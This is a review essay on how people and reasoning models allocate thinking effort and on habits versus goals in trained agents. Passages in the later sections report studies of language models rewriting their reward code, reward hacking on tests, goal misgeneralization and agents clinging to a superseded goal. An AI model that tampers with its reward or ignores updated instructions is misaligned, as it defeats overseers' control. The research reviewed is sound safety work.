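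"Habit" here means a practised way of thinking, not a response that persists after its outcome has lost value. A habit in this sense can still be a search. For example, someone who always compares three options before buying something is following a routine, but their choice still depends on the comparison.

The theory explains why logical skill varies with the setting. People often fail to apply a rule of logic to an abstract puzzle but use the same rule easily in an argument. A general reasoning system should handle both, but a learned routine might start only in familiar settings. The theory also explains why thinking longer can make a judgement worse. In studies by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people with good mathematical skills sometimes misread data on gun control that contradicted their politics. Leibo and colleagues suggest that political identity shapes the first steps of the chain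 of thought, and that skilled people then find better excuses for rejecting the correct calculation.

But the paper reports no new experiment, and theories with two systems can explain many of the same findings. They can also allow for the slow system sometimes defending what the fast one has already decided. Blocking inner speech does little specific harm to logical reasoning, so if deliberation is a chain of learned steps, the steps cannot all be words. Leibo and colleagues allow for this, since their patterns can be any contents that the brain briefly holds active. That makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because nobody can read such a chain the way they can read a model's text.

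### People and reasoning models learning the same games

Comparing people and models directly requires giving both the same unfamiliar task. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 32 people who learned simple video games in a brain scanner. Nobody told the players the rules, and the objects were plain coloured squares. Eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families played the same games through text descriptions and could read their own earlier reasoning at each step.

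Botos and colleagues measured how many steps each player took to win a level for the first time and compared the spread of these numbers with that of the human players. A score of 0 would be a perfect match. The reasoning models scored between 0.28 and 0.65. Two programs that learned each game by reinforcement learning scored 3.07 and 3.22 because they needed far more experience. One was model-free and the other searched with a learned model, so the ability to look ahead was not enough to make a program learn like a person. Like people, the reasoning models started with broad knowledge, which in their case came from training.

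Although people and the models had similar timing in their first wins, people solved 75% of their levels, while the models solved between 11% and 65%. The timing comparison includes only levels that a player won, so we can infer little from it about the levels where the models failed.

A second difference was that people needed fewer steps to win a level again after winning it once, with a median of 32 steps compared with medians of 45 to 88 across the models. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when their reasoning had described a shorter one. This repetition was rarer in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

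In one recorded run, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote long passages at the start of an attempt and when it met something new, and short ones during familiar moves. Rats pause in a similar pattern, though a single run is weak evidence.

Botos and colleagues also used the models' internal activity to predict the players' brain activity. The best correlations, in visual areas, were about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for the reinforcement-learning programs. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation, but the same models with random weights did much worse.

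This match reflects a shared representation of the current situation and does not show that people and models plan alike. The researchers recorded each model's activity after it had read the state of the game but before it wrote any reasoning, and they cleared its memory between steps. Removing 90% of the recent history from the input barely changed the result. The model that best predicted brain activity was also not the one that played most like a person. To compare the planning itself, researchers would have to record a model while it reasons about the same moves a person is considering. This is difficult because the two soon make different choices and end up in different situations.

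## Matching thinking time to difficulty

A chess player who spends five minutes on one move has five minutes less for the rest of the game, and a company that runs a reasoning model pays for every token the model generates. Thinking longer is therefore only sometimes worth it. Researchers have studied whether people and reasoning models use their thinking time where it helps most.

### The value of computation

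*Rational metareasoning*, a framework that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed for AI programs, treats thinking as an action with its own benefits and costs. The net benefit is the *value of computation*:

value of computation = E[ worth of the best option after thinking ] − worth of the best option now − cost of time

E is the average over everything that thinking might reveal. Suppose a chess player values each move by the chance of winning after it. Move one has a value of 0.50. The player estimates move two at 0.45, but thinking will show that its true value is either 0.65 (with probability 0.3) or about 0.364 (with probability 0.7). The player will switch to move two in the first case and stay with move one in the second. The expected value after thinking is therefore 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.545, a gain of 0.045. Thinking is worthwhile if the time it takes lowers the chance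 of winning by 0.02, but not if it lowers it by 0.06.

In seven out of ten such positions, the player will think and then play move one anyway. Thinking can therefore be worthwhile on average even though it usually doesn't change the move.

The value of computation also differs from difficulty. Suppose thinking would show that move two is worth either 0.49 or 0.43. The position may be just as hard to judge, but neither result would change the player's choice, so thinking has no benefit. A problem can also be too hard to solve with any practical amount of thinking. But an easy check, such as whether the opponent can capture the queen, can save the game.

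An agent can apply the same rule repeatedly, continuing to think as long as the expected benefit of the next step justifies the extra time. But a rule that considers only one step at a time can stop too early. In chess, a sacrifice may look bad when searched to three plies and turn out to win at the fourth, so none of the first three steps seems to help.

As with the gain from replay, an agent cannot calculate the value of computation exactly without first doing the computation. It therefore needs a quick way to judge how long to think. It could learn one from experience, which would amortize the decision to deliberate.

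### Time per move in online chess

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether people think longer when doing so helps more. They analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million Lichess games played under 11 time limits. They left out the first moves of each game, which players often memorize, and the last moves of very long games.

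To estimate the benefit of thinking in a position, they used the chess engine Stockfish. They took its top move from a search of depth 1 as the player's first idea, and used a search of depth 15 to approximate the best move and each move's true winning chances. The benefit is the difference in winning chances between the best move and the first idea, which is zero if the two moves are the same.

At every time limit, players thought longer in positions with a larger benefit. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, both about 1.1% of the starting time. The relationship was modestly stronger for better players. It remained when Russek and colleagues replaced the shallow search with a program trained to imitate weaker players, so it was not just a result of the moves Stockfish's shallow search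 favors resembling experts' first ideas.

Players cannot know the benefit before they think. Russek and colleagues therefore calculated an *expected* benefit, which treats each move's true value as uncertain, as in the example with two moves. This predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even when the first idea was the best move, players thought longer if the expected benefit was high. However, the calculation assumes players know how unreliable their first estimates are, and the researchers took that information from the deep search.

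They also measured the cost of time directly, from how often players won with a given position and a given amount of time left. Losing time cost more when there was little left, and the cost rose faster than in proportion to the time spent. A simple formula with these properties is:

cost = a · (time spent / time left)^b, with b above 1

A player should think only until this cost equals the benefit. If b is 2, four times the benefit justifies only twice the thinking time. Players' thinking times also rose less and less steeply as the benefit increased.

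But within a game, players did not follow the measured costs closely. They should have sped up steadily as their time ran down, but they were slowest when they had an intermediate amount left. They also played at different speeds under different time limits even when the time left and the position's value were the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may remember a typical thinking time for each kind of game, which would be a fast rule that works well on average.

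The study does not show how players decide when to think. They might estimate the benefit of thinking, but positions where that benefit is large may also look more complicated, and players could be responding only to the complication. The data set is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but its size does not help to distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Planning depth in a gem-collecting puzzle

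People can also adjust how far ahead they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025), participants traced a path on a phone screen to collect every gem in a grid without visiting any point twice. They had 60 seconds per puzzle and could undo their steps. The study recruited 160 people and analysed the 65 who attempted at least 80 of the 90 puzzles.

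Each puzzle had a minimum planning depth between 1 and 8. A player could solve a depth-1 puzzle by always going to the nearest gem. In a depth-5 puzzle, a program that planned a route through only four gems at a time would reach a dead end. Eluchans and colleagues ran eight versions of such a program, with depths from 1 to 8, and compared the number of gems each version collected with the number people collected before first undoing a step.

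In each of the eight groups of puzzles, the program with the minimum necessary depth was most often the best match to people. This adjustable depth also described people better than any single fixed depth. When the researchers added random moves to the programs, the adjustable depth still described people better than fixed depths from 1 to 7, but it was indistinguishable from a fixed depth of 8.

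Participants could have adjusted their planning depth in two ways. They may have judged from a first look how far they needed to plan, or started with a short plan and extended it until it worked. The second method requires no estimate of difficulty. The time participants spent viewing the puzzles did not reliably increase with the required depth, so the study supports flexible planning depth more than flexible thinking time before a first move.

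### Response times and token counts

A reasoning model's response time depends on its hardware, so it can't be compared directly with a person's. Researchers instead count the tokens in the model's chain of thought. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used this measure in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), which gave people and models the same problems from seven kinds of task. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both groups and ARC puzzles took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

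For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between token counts and human response times was 0.57 on average within a task and 0.97 across tasks. The across-task correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it compares only seven averages, and almost any reasonable measure of effort would put simple sums at one end and ARC puzzles at the other. The within-task correlation is a harder test, and there token counts account for about a third of the variation in response times between problems.

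Problem length could explain part of that match, since longer texts take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more. Arthur (2026) controlled for length statistically in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. The 120 participants each read 40 of 160 sentence pairs from short stories and chose which of two explanations fitted better. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance.

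Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the ARC data from the earlier comparison.

| What the study compared | Model | Correlation with human time |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for seven kinds of task (de Varda and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.97 |
| Problems within each task (de Varda and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 |
| Story explanations, adjusted for length (Arthur) | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
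| Story explanations, adjusted for length | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Story explanations, adjusted for length | DeepSeek-V3, asked to think step by step | 0.20 |
| ARC puzzles (Wang) | five reasoning models | 0.16–0.30 |

The match remains after adjusting for length, but it varies widely between models and tasks. The difference between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which has no special reasoning training, was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain how much of the match such training produces.

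Arthur also found that people and models tended to make mistakes on the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Averaging several runs with some randomness improved the match between human and model thinking effort for two of three models, probably because a single chain of thought is a noisy measure of effort.

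### Shared computation or verbosity

Several researchers disputed what the match means. In a 2026 letter, Ivan Vankov and colleagues reported that changing the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, barely affected its accuracy in five of six tasks, and that the model wrote long passages about questions such as 2 + 2. They concluded that models may have learned how much text to write for a type of question without using the text to work out the answer. Yueqing Hu raised a related concern that the text might not reflect the underlying computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of the text can predict human thinking time even if the text does not accurately describe the computation.

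In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) then tested whether the match depends on the effort setting. They gave six kinds of reasoning problem to GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. Within tasks, the average correlations after a standard transformation were 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562. Across tasks, the correlation was about 0.89 at every setting.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote. In arithmetic, the models produced about as many tokens on the high setting as on the low one. Hu and Wang interpret the setting as an upper limit that the models rarely reached. If the amount of text stayed almost the same, the match would have too, whatever its cause, so the unchanged match does little to support their suggestion that training had already fixed how the models divide their effort between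 problems. The statistical tests were also inconclusive, since the data were only about 2.4 times as probable if the setting had no effect as if it had one.

Their comparison of easier and harder sums is more informative. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, such as sums of three numbers instead of two. These comparisons are not independent, because they include each of 16 contrasts at all three effort settings. People took longer over sums that required carrying when the numbers were written as digits, but not reliably longer when they were written as words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern. A general tendency to write a lot would not produce such specific differences.

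But a model could have learned which problems *look* hard. Palod (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained transformers on records of a standard search algorithm solving mazes. The number of steps the algorithm needs is an exact measure of a maze's difficulty. On unfamiliar mazes, the length of a model's text corresponded only loosely to that number. The match was better on mazes similar to those in training, which suggests the models recalled roughly how long such solutions are. These models were trained only on mazes, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

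How a model learns to reason also matters. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study of distilled reasoning models, in which the average correlation with human times was 0.64 for the teachers and 0.34 for the students. The students had learned to write long solutions, but they were worse than the teachers at matching their length to difficulty.

A fair test would use problems that look easy but require many steps, and problems that look hard but have a short solution. If models wrote more for the first kind, that would be evidence that the match between thinking time and difficulty comes from computation rather than recall.

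### Too much thought and too little

Models that usually write more about harder problems can still allocate their reasoning poorly. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reasoning should increase in proportion to a question's complexity. If so, a question made of two independent parts should take about as much reasoning as the total for the two parts asked separately. In tests of ten models, most wrote more as a question became more complex, but none met the standard for combined questions (The Decoder, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*).

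In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and square the result, though it was less accurate on the combined task. R1 also writes at length about the simple control sentences in tests of confusing sentences.

A model can be right to write less about a harder question. More thought may not help, in which case the value of computation is too low to justify continuing, or two parts of the question may share some of the work. In the squaring example, R1's lower accuracy makes it more likely that it stopped too early, but only a test with more reasoning on the same question could confirm this.

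*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compared repeated attempts at the same questions. On several problems from a difficult mathematics competition, R1's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning up to a point, then fell. In multiplication, reasoning length made little difference. R1 was always right with numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong with numbers of more than twelve.

Long reasoning often accompanies wrong answers in other tasks too. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people in a story know or believe. Errors were concentrated among the longest responses, especially in the most complex of the three question sets.

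Wang found that people's successful attempts at an ARC puzzle took about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The same difference appeared in a set of intuitive reasoning problems. In a third task, about relations between objects, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately.

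People apparently gave up quickly in some of their failed attempts at ARC puzzles, but did a lot of work in others. The fastest quarter of these attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt in the ARC puzzles and more repetition in the relational task than successful attempts did, even at the same length.

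None of these comparisons shows that longer reasoning causes errors. A model that has made a mistake may keep writing because it has not found an answer, and stopping it earlier would not fix the mistake. Wang proposes randomly assigning different token limits to repeated attempts at the same problem. If accuracy rises with the limit, long reasoning is worthwhile even though many long attempts fail. If accuracy levels off while the text keeps growing, the extra tokens are wasted.

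### How reasoning models control their effort

In 2026, users and developers have several ways to control how long a model reasons. The simplest is a setting such as low, medium or high, whose effect depends on the model and the task. In Hu and Wang's tests, the setting barely changed how long GPT-OSS reasoned, but *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports large differences for GPT-5. When the test presented one option as the default, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. For the strongest models, more reasoning could make choices less sensitive to such nudges. Arthur found that higher effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of the story problems, but Vankov's group found almost no benefit in most of its tasks. Both results make sense if more reasoning mainly helps with problems that a model can almost solve.

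How much a model reasons does not depend only on the setting. At the same setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a default option as without one.

A *budget* instead limits the number of tokens a model can use for thinking. With a limit of 2,000, a model that would have used 300 is unaffected, while one that would have used 5,000 has to answer early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, let users set such a limit. A budget does not help the model identify which questions deserve more thought.

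Developers can also add a *length penalty* during training:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus a small amount per token

Suppose the penalty is 0.00001 per token. Another 2,000 tokens then reduce the reward by 0.02, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points. The value of computation includes a similar deduction for time. Without a penalty, training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to shorten a model's attempts at questions it will get wrong anyway, which may be one reason failed attempts are so long. But a penalty that is too high could also teach a model to give up on questions it could have learned to solve.

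In another approach, Zhang and colleagues generated several solutions to each combined question and trained the model on one whose length was close to the total length of the solutions to the two parts. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced the deviation from that total by 40.5%. A model with 8 billion parameters became about five percentage points more accurate on average. The method improved accuracy more than ordinary training on example solutions did, so training on examples alone does not explain the whole gain.

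Finally, a model can *learn when to reason*. Thinkless and AdaptThink train models to choose between answering directly and reasoning first. According to The Decoder, the resulting models did no better than others on combined questions, but that test does not measure whether they save tokens on easy questions, which is their main purpose. Jensen and colleagues' maze network also learned when to pause.

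Outside researchers can measure effort only indirectly in many commercial models, because the developers hide the original reasoning and show a summary. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* therefore uses the number of tokens the user pays for to estimate effort. That number includes the final answer, so a model that reasons briefly but writes a long answer can appear to have thought hard.

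### Why similar times do not imply similar mechanisms

Two systems can take longer on the same problems while solving them in different ways. A person might add 48 and 37 column by column, while a program counts up from 48 in 37 steps. Both take longer than they would for 4 + 3, so their times would be correlated. A better test of whether they use the same method is a sum that should be quick by one method and slow by the other, such as 400 + 300, which is easy to add by columns but takes the program 300 steps.

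Differences such as the effect of carrying are therefore more informative than an overall correlation, because a program that counts up would not slow down specifically when a sum requires carrying. But a model could show this effect without working much like a brain. The usual written method includes an extra step for carrying, so a model that learned the method from human text would write more tokens for those sums, even if it performed the steps differently from people.

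Response times and token counts also include different things. A person's response time includes reading and pressing a key, whereas a token count leaves out the amount of computation within each forward pass. Marin Dujmović, who criticized the original comparison in another letter, pointed out that a bird and a car can behave similarly in some respects without working the same way. De Varda and colleagues accept that their result does not show that people and models use the same algorithm, but argue that the similarity still needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that some problems require more steps for any system that solves them one step at a time.

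Despite this match, Wang's results show that people and models differ in when they stop. To compare their mechanisms, researchers could limit people's time and models' tokens on the same problems and see whether both start to fail on the same ones. They could also change an intermediate result, such as a carried digit, and check whether people and models then make the same mistake.

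## Habits as a model of how trained systems pursue goals

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding good behaviour, and they want to know whether such a system then pursues the reward, the results that earned it, or nothing in particular. Animal habits suggest that it might pursue nothing in particular. A rat with a habit keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, so past rewards can produce behaviour that isn't directed at a goal. A trained policy might similarly repeat the actions that earned reward without representing the reward at all.

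### Reward as a reinforcer

*Policy-gradient* methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, adjust a policy directly after each action:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigned to the action it took. Changing the weights along the gradient makes that action more likely, and a larger reward produces a larger change.

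Suppose the policy for the maze with two turns has a single weight, h, and turns left with probability 1 / (1 + e^−h). At h = 0 this is 50%. With a learning rate of 0.1, one left turn to the food worth 8 raises h by 0.1 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability of turning left rises to 60%. One right turn to the food worth 6 would have lowered h by 0.3 and raised the probability of turning right to 57%. Over many trials, the increases in h outweigh the decreases, and the policy learns to turn left. But h contains no record of the food or of the number 8, and reward no longer enters any calculation once training stops.

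Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued on these grounds that reward is not what a trained agent optimizes. In his example, a person eats pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they also led to the meal. Similarly, if a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's tendency to recognize and pick up rubbish. The robot could later learn what the button does and still have no reason to press it.

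The forum post *Two notions of a goal* discusses Turner's claim and distinguishes between learning from feedback and choosing actions. After training, an artificial agent only chooses actions, while people do both throughout their lives.

Turner's argument does not rule out agents that pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. In 2022 he thought training was unlikely to produce such an agent, partly because an agent would not have thoughts about reward early enough for training to strengthen them. He later withdrew this part of the argument for language models, which are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

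In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of tasks where the models could get the reward without doing the work. The models then occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward. This is closer to seeking reward than ordinary reward hacking is, because a model that writes the expected test answers into a program may only be repeating a shortcut that training reinforced.

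### Shards and learned optimizers

Turner and Quintin Pope developed the idea of reinforcement into a theory of human values. As CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes it, values are influences on decisions, or *shards*, that particular contexts activate. For instance, when a friend smiles, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Many such events build a "friendship" shard.

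Like a habit, a shard is formed by past reinforcement and activated by a cue. But a person influenced by a friendship shard may plan a visit, and drop the plan if the friend is away. Shard theory therefore does not claim that all learned behaviour is habitual by the standard of the devaluation test.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can also produce a *learned optimizer*, a network that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. One reason is that storing responses takes memory. In a maze with 100 squares and food on any one of them, a policy must store responses for about 10,000 combinations of the agent's position and the food's. For 1,000 such mazes it must store about ten million, while a single search procedure would work in all of them. Training on varied tasks with a preference for compact solutions should therefore favour search.

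A search needs an objective, but training rewards only behaviour. Training therefore does not rule out any objective that produces well-rewarded behaviour in training, even one that would lead to quite different behaviour elsewhere.

*Value Formation* describes how an agent could get from stored responses to such an objective:

1. Training first produces simple rules that recommend actions in particular situations and together earn a fair share of the reward.
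2. These rules are not enough in a complicated environment, so training adds a general search that can look for ways to reach any target.
3. Aiming the search directly at reward would bypass the rules and lose the knowledge they contain. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it lets the rules set the targets instead.
4. The search works out what each rule tends to achieve and pursues those results directly. Over time, it combines them into one objective.

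In this account, as in Turner's, the internal objective need not be reward. The main difference from shard theory is that development is expected to end with a single objective instead of many influences. The account is also a thought experiment that assumes the most important step, the appearance of a general search.

The Sokoban network shows that model-free training can produce something close to search, though it is specialized for moving boxes to targets. In Leela's chess network, a preference for safety sometimes overrides a winning attack that earlier layers had found, which looks more like competing influences than a single objective. So far there is evidence for parts of both theories, but not for the unified optimizer at the end of the process.

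### Four frozen agents

The maze can show how a habit differs from a lack of search. As before, the left turn leads to food worth 8 and the right turn to food worth 6. Consider four agents whose weights no longer change:

- The *fixed policy* always turns left.
- The *informed policy* receives the current worth of both foods as input. It has learned to turn left when the first food is worth more and right when the second is.
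- The *up-to-date searcher* predicts which food each turn leads to and compares what the foods are worth now.
- The *outdated searcher* makes the same predictions but takes each food's value from a network that it trained earlier.

In a devaluation test, the food on the left becomes worthless. The informed policy and the up-to-date searcher turn right. The fixed policy and the outdated searcher still turn left, the searcher because it still assigns the food a value of 8.

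Now suppose the foods keep their original values but swap places, and the agents receive a new map. The fixed policy cannot use the map, and neither can the informed policy, which learned its responses when the first food was always on the left. Both turn left and get 6. The two searchers look up the new locations, turn right and get 8. The outdated searcher succeeds because its stored values are still correct.

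| Agent | Food on the left becomes worthless | Foods swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | fails | fails |
| Informed policy | passes | fails |
| Up-to-date searcher | passes | passes |
| Outdated searcher | fails | passes |

All four patterns are different, so searching and tracking an outcome's current worth are separate properties. The most important case for AI safety is the outdated searcher, which searches for ways to reach an outcome without updating what that outcome is worth. It could find its way around new walls and locked doors to reach food that no longer has any value to it.

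The results also depend on training. If the informed policy had been trained on many maps as well as many food values, it could pass both tests without searching. A test is therefore most informative when it changes something that stayed constant during training.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment of this kind with CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

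Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This happens even though the designers scored the agent correctly throughout. They also point out that goal misgeneralization does not require a learned optimizer, so an agent running a stored policy can pursue the wrong goal too.

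More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

The agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose moves and a *critic* that estimated the value of each situation during training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin had no detectable effect on its estimates. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The actor kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. If it had been heading for the place where the critic's estimate was highest, it would have stopped just before the wall or come back to it. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

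### Habit or another goal

The CoinRun agent did more than replay a fixed series of button presses, because every level had different obstacles. It may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it may have learned a set of responses such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way". The experiment with the wall supports the second explanation, because the agent ran past the place where levels had always ended in training.

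A long detour would be a better test. Suppose the only route to the end of a level first goes further left than any route in training. An agent that is trying to reach the end of the level should take it, while an agent that tends to run right should get stuck. Getting stuck could also mean that the agent cannot plan such a long route, so researchers would need to check that it can make the same detour for something it reliably pursues. They could also look for an internal representation of the destination, change it and see whether the agent heads somewhere else.

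Outcome devaluation would not help here because the CoinRun policy has no input that shows the current value of the coin or the end of the level. After training, it cannot respond to a change in either value, regardless of how it works internally. To make the test meaningful, researchers would have to train an agent that sees the coin's current value on the screen and then test it with new values.

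A maze with keys and chests comes closer to a devaluation test. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, which made half of the keys worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The keys lay in different places each time, so a fixed route cannot explain this. The agent pursued keys flexibly but did not take into account whether it needed them to open chests.

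Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares two explanations of an observed path τ:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R)

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d)

The first sum covers possible goals R, and the second covers arbitrary policies d that need not serve any goal. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward but the first sum explains its path better than the second. In a small grid, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that a policy that always went to the goal's old location was an agent. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorized one path and moved at random elsewhere.

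The measure can tell competent pursuit of a goal from a memorized path, but it doesn't show whether a system searches or uses stored responses. A policy that stores a move for every square, with all the moves leading to one corner, would count as an agent even though it does no search. The calculation also requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Habits that agents create for themselves

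In CoinRun, the researchers created the misleading pattern by always putting the coin in the same place. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) found in *Bad Habits* that an agent can also create such a pattern through its own behaviour.

In one maze used by Suau and colleagues, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour. The right goal gives a reward of +1, the wrong one −1, and each step −0.1. At first the agent has to remember the signal. Once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can infer the signal from its location and no longer needs to remember it. Suau and colleagues then added ice that made the agent slide from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, could no longer choose the right goal.

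During training, the same agents' performance on the ice rose at first and then fell as they settled on their preferred paths, while their performance in the normal maze remained good. This decline resembles the rats' loss of sensitivity to devaluation with extensive practice. But the rats had stopped responding to a food's value, whereas these agents had lost track of which goal the signal had made valuable. The agents still used the signal for their first move, so their behavior depended on the goals' current value at that step but not at later ones.

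In another maze, the agent had to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It learned to treat being near the door as a sign that it had the key, which was wrong when it started near the door.

More varied experience often prevented these failures. DQN, which also learns from a store of older experiences, did well in both versions of every maze unless the store was small enough to contain only recent behaviour. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones kept its performance on the ice from declining, but similar noise did not solve the problem with the key. Suau and colleagues deliberately used simple mazes and leave open how common such habits are in realistic tasks.

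### Agents that keep an earlier goal

Language-model agents usually receive their goals as text, so they resemble the informed policy, and changing the text should change what they do. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated stock market where agents could maximize profit or minimize emissions, but not both.

For the first 15 steps, the agent's goal in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the text, was to maximize profit. The researchers then changed this goal to low emissions, without announcing the change, and let the agent continue for 10 steps. In both phases, clients and others sent messages arguing against the current goal. The researchers counted an agent as having switched if, on average, more than about 80% of its investments were in stocks that served the new goal.

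GPT and Gemini models reliably switched goals. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the earlier goal. With its reasoning mode on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, so reasoning may have helped it detect the conflict between its instructions and its past actions.

The models that did not switch resemble a rat with a habit, but they differ in that training did not change their weights during the 15 steps. Everything that carried over was in the text, so a new conversation with the edited instructions would remove it. Schulz and Scheuber use this difference to distinguish *in-context* states, which disappear in a new conversation, from *lasting* states, which are stored in the weights.

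Another of Menon and colleagues' experiments confirms that an agent can continue a behaviour it has not practised itself, whereas a rat could not acquire a habit from a record of another rat's lever presses. On their own, all the newer models pursued profit for 30 steps with almost no drift, even under pressure. They then took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, after it had drifted towards low-emission stocks. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the same direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to pursuing profit.

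The models may have continued a pattern in the text, or they may have treated the earlier decisions as evidence of what the user wanted. The silent edit makes the second explanation plausible, because the history contained 15 steps of profit-seeking and nobody had objected. In a version where the instructions specified from the start when the goal would change, the newer models consistently recognized the new goal, but some did not follow it fully. After inheriting GPT-4o-mini's history in this version, several put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental ones they already held.

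How often a model followed the system prompt did not explain which models drifted. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it was one of the models most prone to drift.

### Behavioural and internal tests

An agent can also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or has wrong beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids in which it could see the walls, its own position and the goal.

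The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This rules out a simple preference for one direction, the kind of tendency that could explain the CoinRun results.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The model adjusted to the key being useless much better than Langosco's agent did, but not completely.

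Probes recovered a blurred map of the grid from the model's activity before it began to reason. They identified about 70–75% of the squares correctly and typically placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their real positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. These mistakes could therefore come from an inaccurate internal map, as in the outdated searcher, rather than from indifference to the goal. But some wrong moves would fit a map with small errors by chance, so 58% probably overstates how many mistakes the internal map explains.

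A separate probe predicted the model's next move with 66% accuracy after the model had reasoned and 42% before. The probe predicted the next five moves in only 7% of cases, though guessing would succeed in 0.1%. It is uncertain whether the model used the information the probes found. Replacing the model's activity changed its moves only when done in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The evidence is therefore weaker than for the Sokoban network, whose moves researchers could redirect by changing its plan.

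### A devaluation experiment for machines

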